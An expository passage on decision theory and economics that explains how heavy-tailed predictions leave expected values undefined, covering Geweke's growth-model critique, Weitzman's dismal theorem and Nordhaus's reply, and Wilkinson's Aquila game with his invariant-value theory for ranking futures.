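The same distribution appears when a forecaster has to estimate a variance. Suppose the forecaster is certain that rewards are normally distributed but doesn't know their mean or variance, and starts with the usual uninformative prior. After n rewards, the prediction for the next one follows Student's t distribution with tail index n − 1. After two rewards, this is a Cauchy distribution. The forecaster is certain that the rewards have a mean, but the prediction has none because very large variances are still too plausible.

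With a third reward, the prediction has a mean. But the expectation of an exponential function of the reward is never finite, however much data there is, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The economist John Geweke pointed out in 2001 that this undermines a standard model of economic growth. In that model, the logarithm of consumption grows by a normally distributed amount each year, and a common choice of utility is −1/C, where C is consumption.

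Suppose 50 years of data show average growth of 2% with a standard deviation of 2%. If the forecaster treats these figures as exact and sets this year's consumption to 1, next year's expected utility is −0.98. If the forecaster allows for uncertainty about the figures, expected utility is minus infinity. The terms that make it infinite start to grow only where next year's consumption is about one part in 5 × 10^21 of this year's. For the whole world economy, that would be much less than a cent.

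Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to climate change in 2009. His *dismal theorem* concerns how much present consumption society should give up for one extra, certain unit in the future. With a heavy-tailed prediction, this amount grows without limit as the lowest consumption the model allows approaches zero. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a breakdown of standard economic tools such as cost-benefit analysis.

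William Nordhaus replied in the same year that the choice of distribution matters, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The probability of ruin must fall slowly enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A fixed floor under consumption therefore removes the infinity. This is a good answer to anyone who takes the infinity literally, but not a full answer to Weitzman, whose theorem already includes a floor and shows that the result can depend mainly on where the economist puts it. The mean of a capped loss depends on its cap in the same way.

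### The value of the future

A limit on money or memory does not obviously limit the total value of everything that will ever happen. Wilkinson argues that, given what we now know, this total has no expected value. If so, the problem affects anyone who accepts three moral claims: that the value of a life does not depend on when or where someone lives it, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all lives, and that the better of two options is the one with the higher expected value. If the expected value is undefined, these claims imply that no option is ever better than another, or even exactly as good as itself.

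Wilkinson's simpler argument is that someone might one day play a Pasadena game with moral value as the prize. If the probability of this is above zero, the whole future has no expected value. Wilkinson does not find this fully convincing, because a person may know enough to give the game a probability of zero. Ruling out one strange probability distribution is also less overconfident than ruling out an outcome.

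The main argument uses a model of the distant future, too far ahead for our evidence to allow specific predictions. Life may survive until then and spread to separate clusters, such as groups of galaxies. As the universe expands, clusters move apart until nothing that happens in one can affect another, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each year, a cluster has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding a new one, and Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out. The value of the future is then proportional to the total number of cluster-years, which is the sum of the years that each cluster lasts. For simplicity, the model treats the average cluster-year as equally likely to be good or bad, by the same amount.

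Wilkinson replaces the exact distribution of this total with a simpler one, the *Aquila game*, whose density is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5),

where a and b are positive constants. Its tail index is ½, so its tails are heavier than the Cauchy's, and averaging repeated plays only increases the spread. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the game becomes skewed, but it still has no mean.

One objection is that growth cannot continue forever. Wilkinson replies that we don't know this, and that the total in the Aquila game is always finite anyway. Another objection is that a physical catastrophe might destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that such catastrophes may be impossible, and that any chance that they are impossible is enough to keep the tails heavy.

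However, the power-law tail in Wilkinson's formula for the total number of cluster-years continues forever only if clusters die out and multiply at exactly the same rate. If they multiply 1% more slowly than they die out, the expected total is finite and equals 100 average cluster lifetimes for each initial cluster. If they multiply 1% faster, there is about a 1% chance that they never all die out and the total is infinite, a possibility Wilkinson sets aside.

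The conclusion can still hold if the agent is uncertain about the rates. Suppose clusters multiply slightly more slowly than they die out, and the agent considers all small gaps between the rates about equally likely. The expected total is inversely proportional to the gap, so its average over gaps down to zero is infinite. If good and bad futures are both possible, the mean is again undefined, though the tail index is now 1 instead of ½. The argument therefore depends less on the exact model than on whether the agent rules out nearly equal rates.

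### Comparing futures

Wilkinson tests extensions of expected value theory on five choices that people plausibly face. The table shows the results for weak expectation, for relative expectation with payoffs matched by rank, and for the theory he proposes.

| Choice | Weak expectation | Relative expectation | Wilkinson's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two breakfast cereals, with no known effect on the future | No answer | Equal | Equal |
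| Save a life now, or do nothing | No answer | Save | Save |
| Make a good future more likely, if life survives | No answer | Do it | Do it |
| Make survival more likely | No answer | No answer | Depends on the skew |
| Several of these effects at once | No answer | No answer | Gives a ranking |

Weak expectation fails in every case because the average of repeated Aquila games does not converge. Relative expectation fails when an action changes the probability of survival, because it would then have to compare the game with a sure outcome. Wilkinson thinks a theory that gives no guidance about extinction is inadequate. Meacham's theory, which adds principal values to relative expectation, also ranks all five pairs.

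Wilkinson's proposal starts from the *invariant value* of a gamble. List the payoffs from worst to best, so that v(P) is the payoff a fraction P of the way along. Remove a small probability ε from each end, calculate the expectation of the rest, and let ε shrink:

lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of v(P) dP.

For the Aquila game the two sides cancel at every ε, so its invariant value is 0. Adding s to every payoff adds s to the invariant value, which is not always true of principal values. A skewed game has no finite invariant value, so the full theory takes the difference between two gambles at each P, applies the same procedure to it, and ranks the first gamble higher if the limit is positive.

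Under the theory, reducing the risk of extinction has no value if good and bad futures are equally likely. If good futures are even slightly more likely, any increase in the probability of survival is worth more than any finite benefit today. If bad futures are even slightly more likely, any such increase is worse than any finite harm. Wilkinson calls this implication perhaps surprising and counterintuitive, but suspects that no faithful extension of expected value can avoid it.

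A rough calculation shows how such a conclusion arises. Suppose the size of the future's value exceeds t with probability 1/√t for every t above 1, and an action raises the chance that this value is positive by one in a billion. If we ignore all futures larger than M in size, the action is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁹ × √M, which exceeds 1 only when M is above 2.5 × 10^17. The case for the action therefore depends entirely on futures at least that large, where no evidence supports the model.

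Wilkinson concedes that his theory violates independence, but argues that any theory satisfying it must give up some other plausible condition. He also considers abandoning risk neutrality, for example with a utility that grows more slowly than value in both directions. In the Aquila game, a fourth root would give a finite mean because it raises the tail index from ½ to 2. A square root raises it only to 1, which is not enough. Wilkinson is reluctant to choose an attitude to risk just because it makes hard cases tractable.

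Wilkinson's argument could also undermine his own solution. If a tiny probability of an Aquila game is enough to make expected value fail, a tiny probability of a worse game may be enough to make invariant value fail. In the alternating St Petersburg game, for example, the truncated expectation keeps moving between −2/3 and −1/3 as ε shrinks, so the theory cannot rank the game against a sure −1/2. Wilkinson accepts that more complicated models of the future might produce gambles that no extension can compare, and says that this would revive the case for risk sensitivity.
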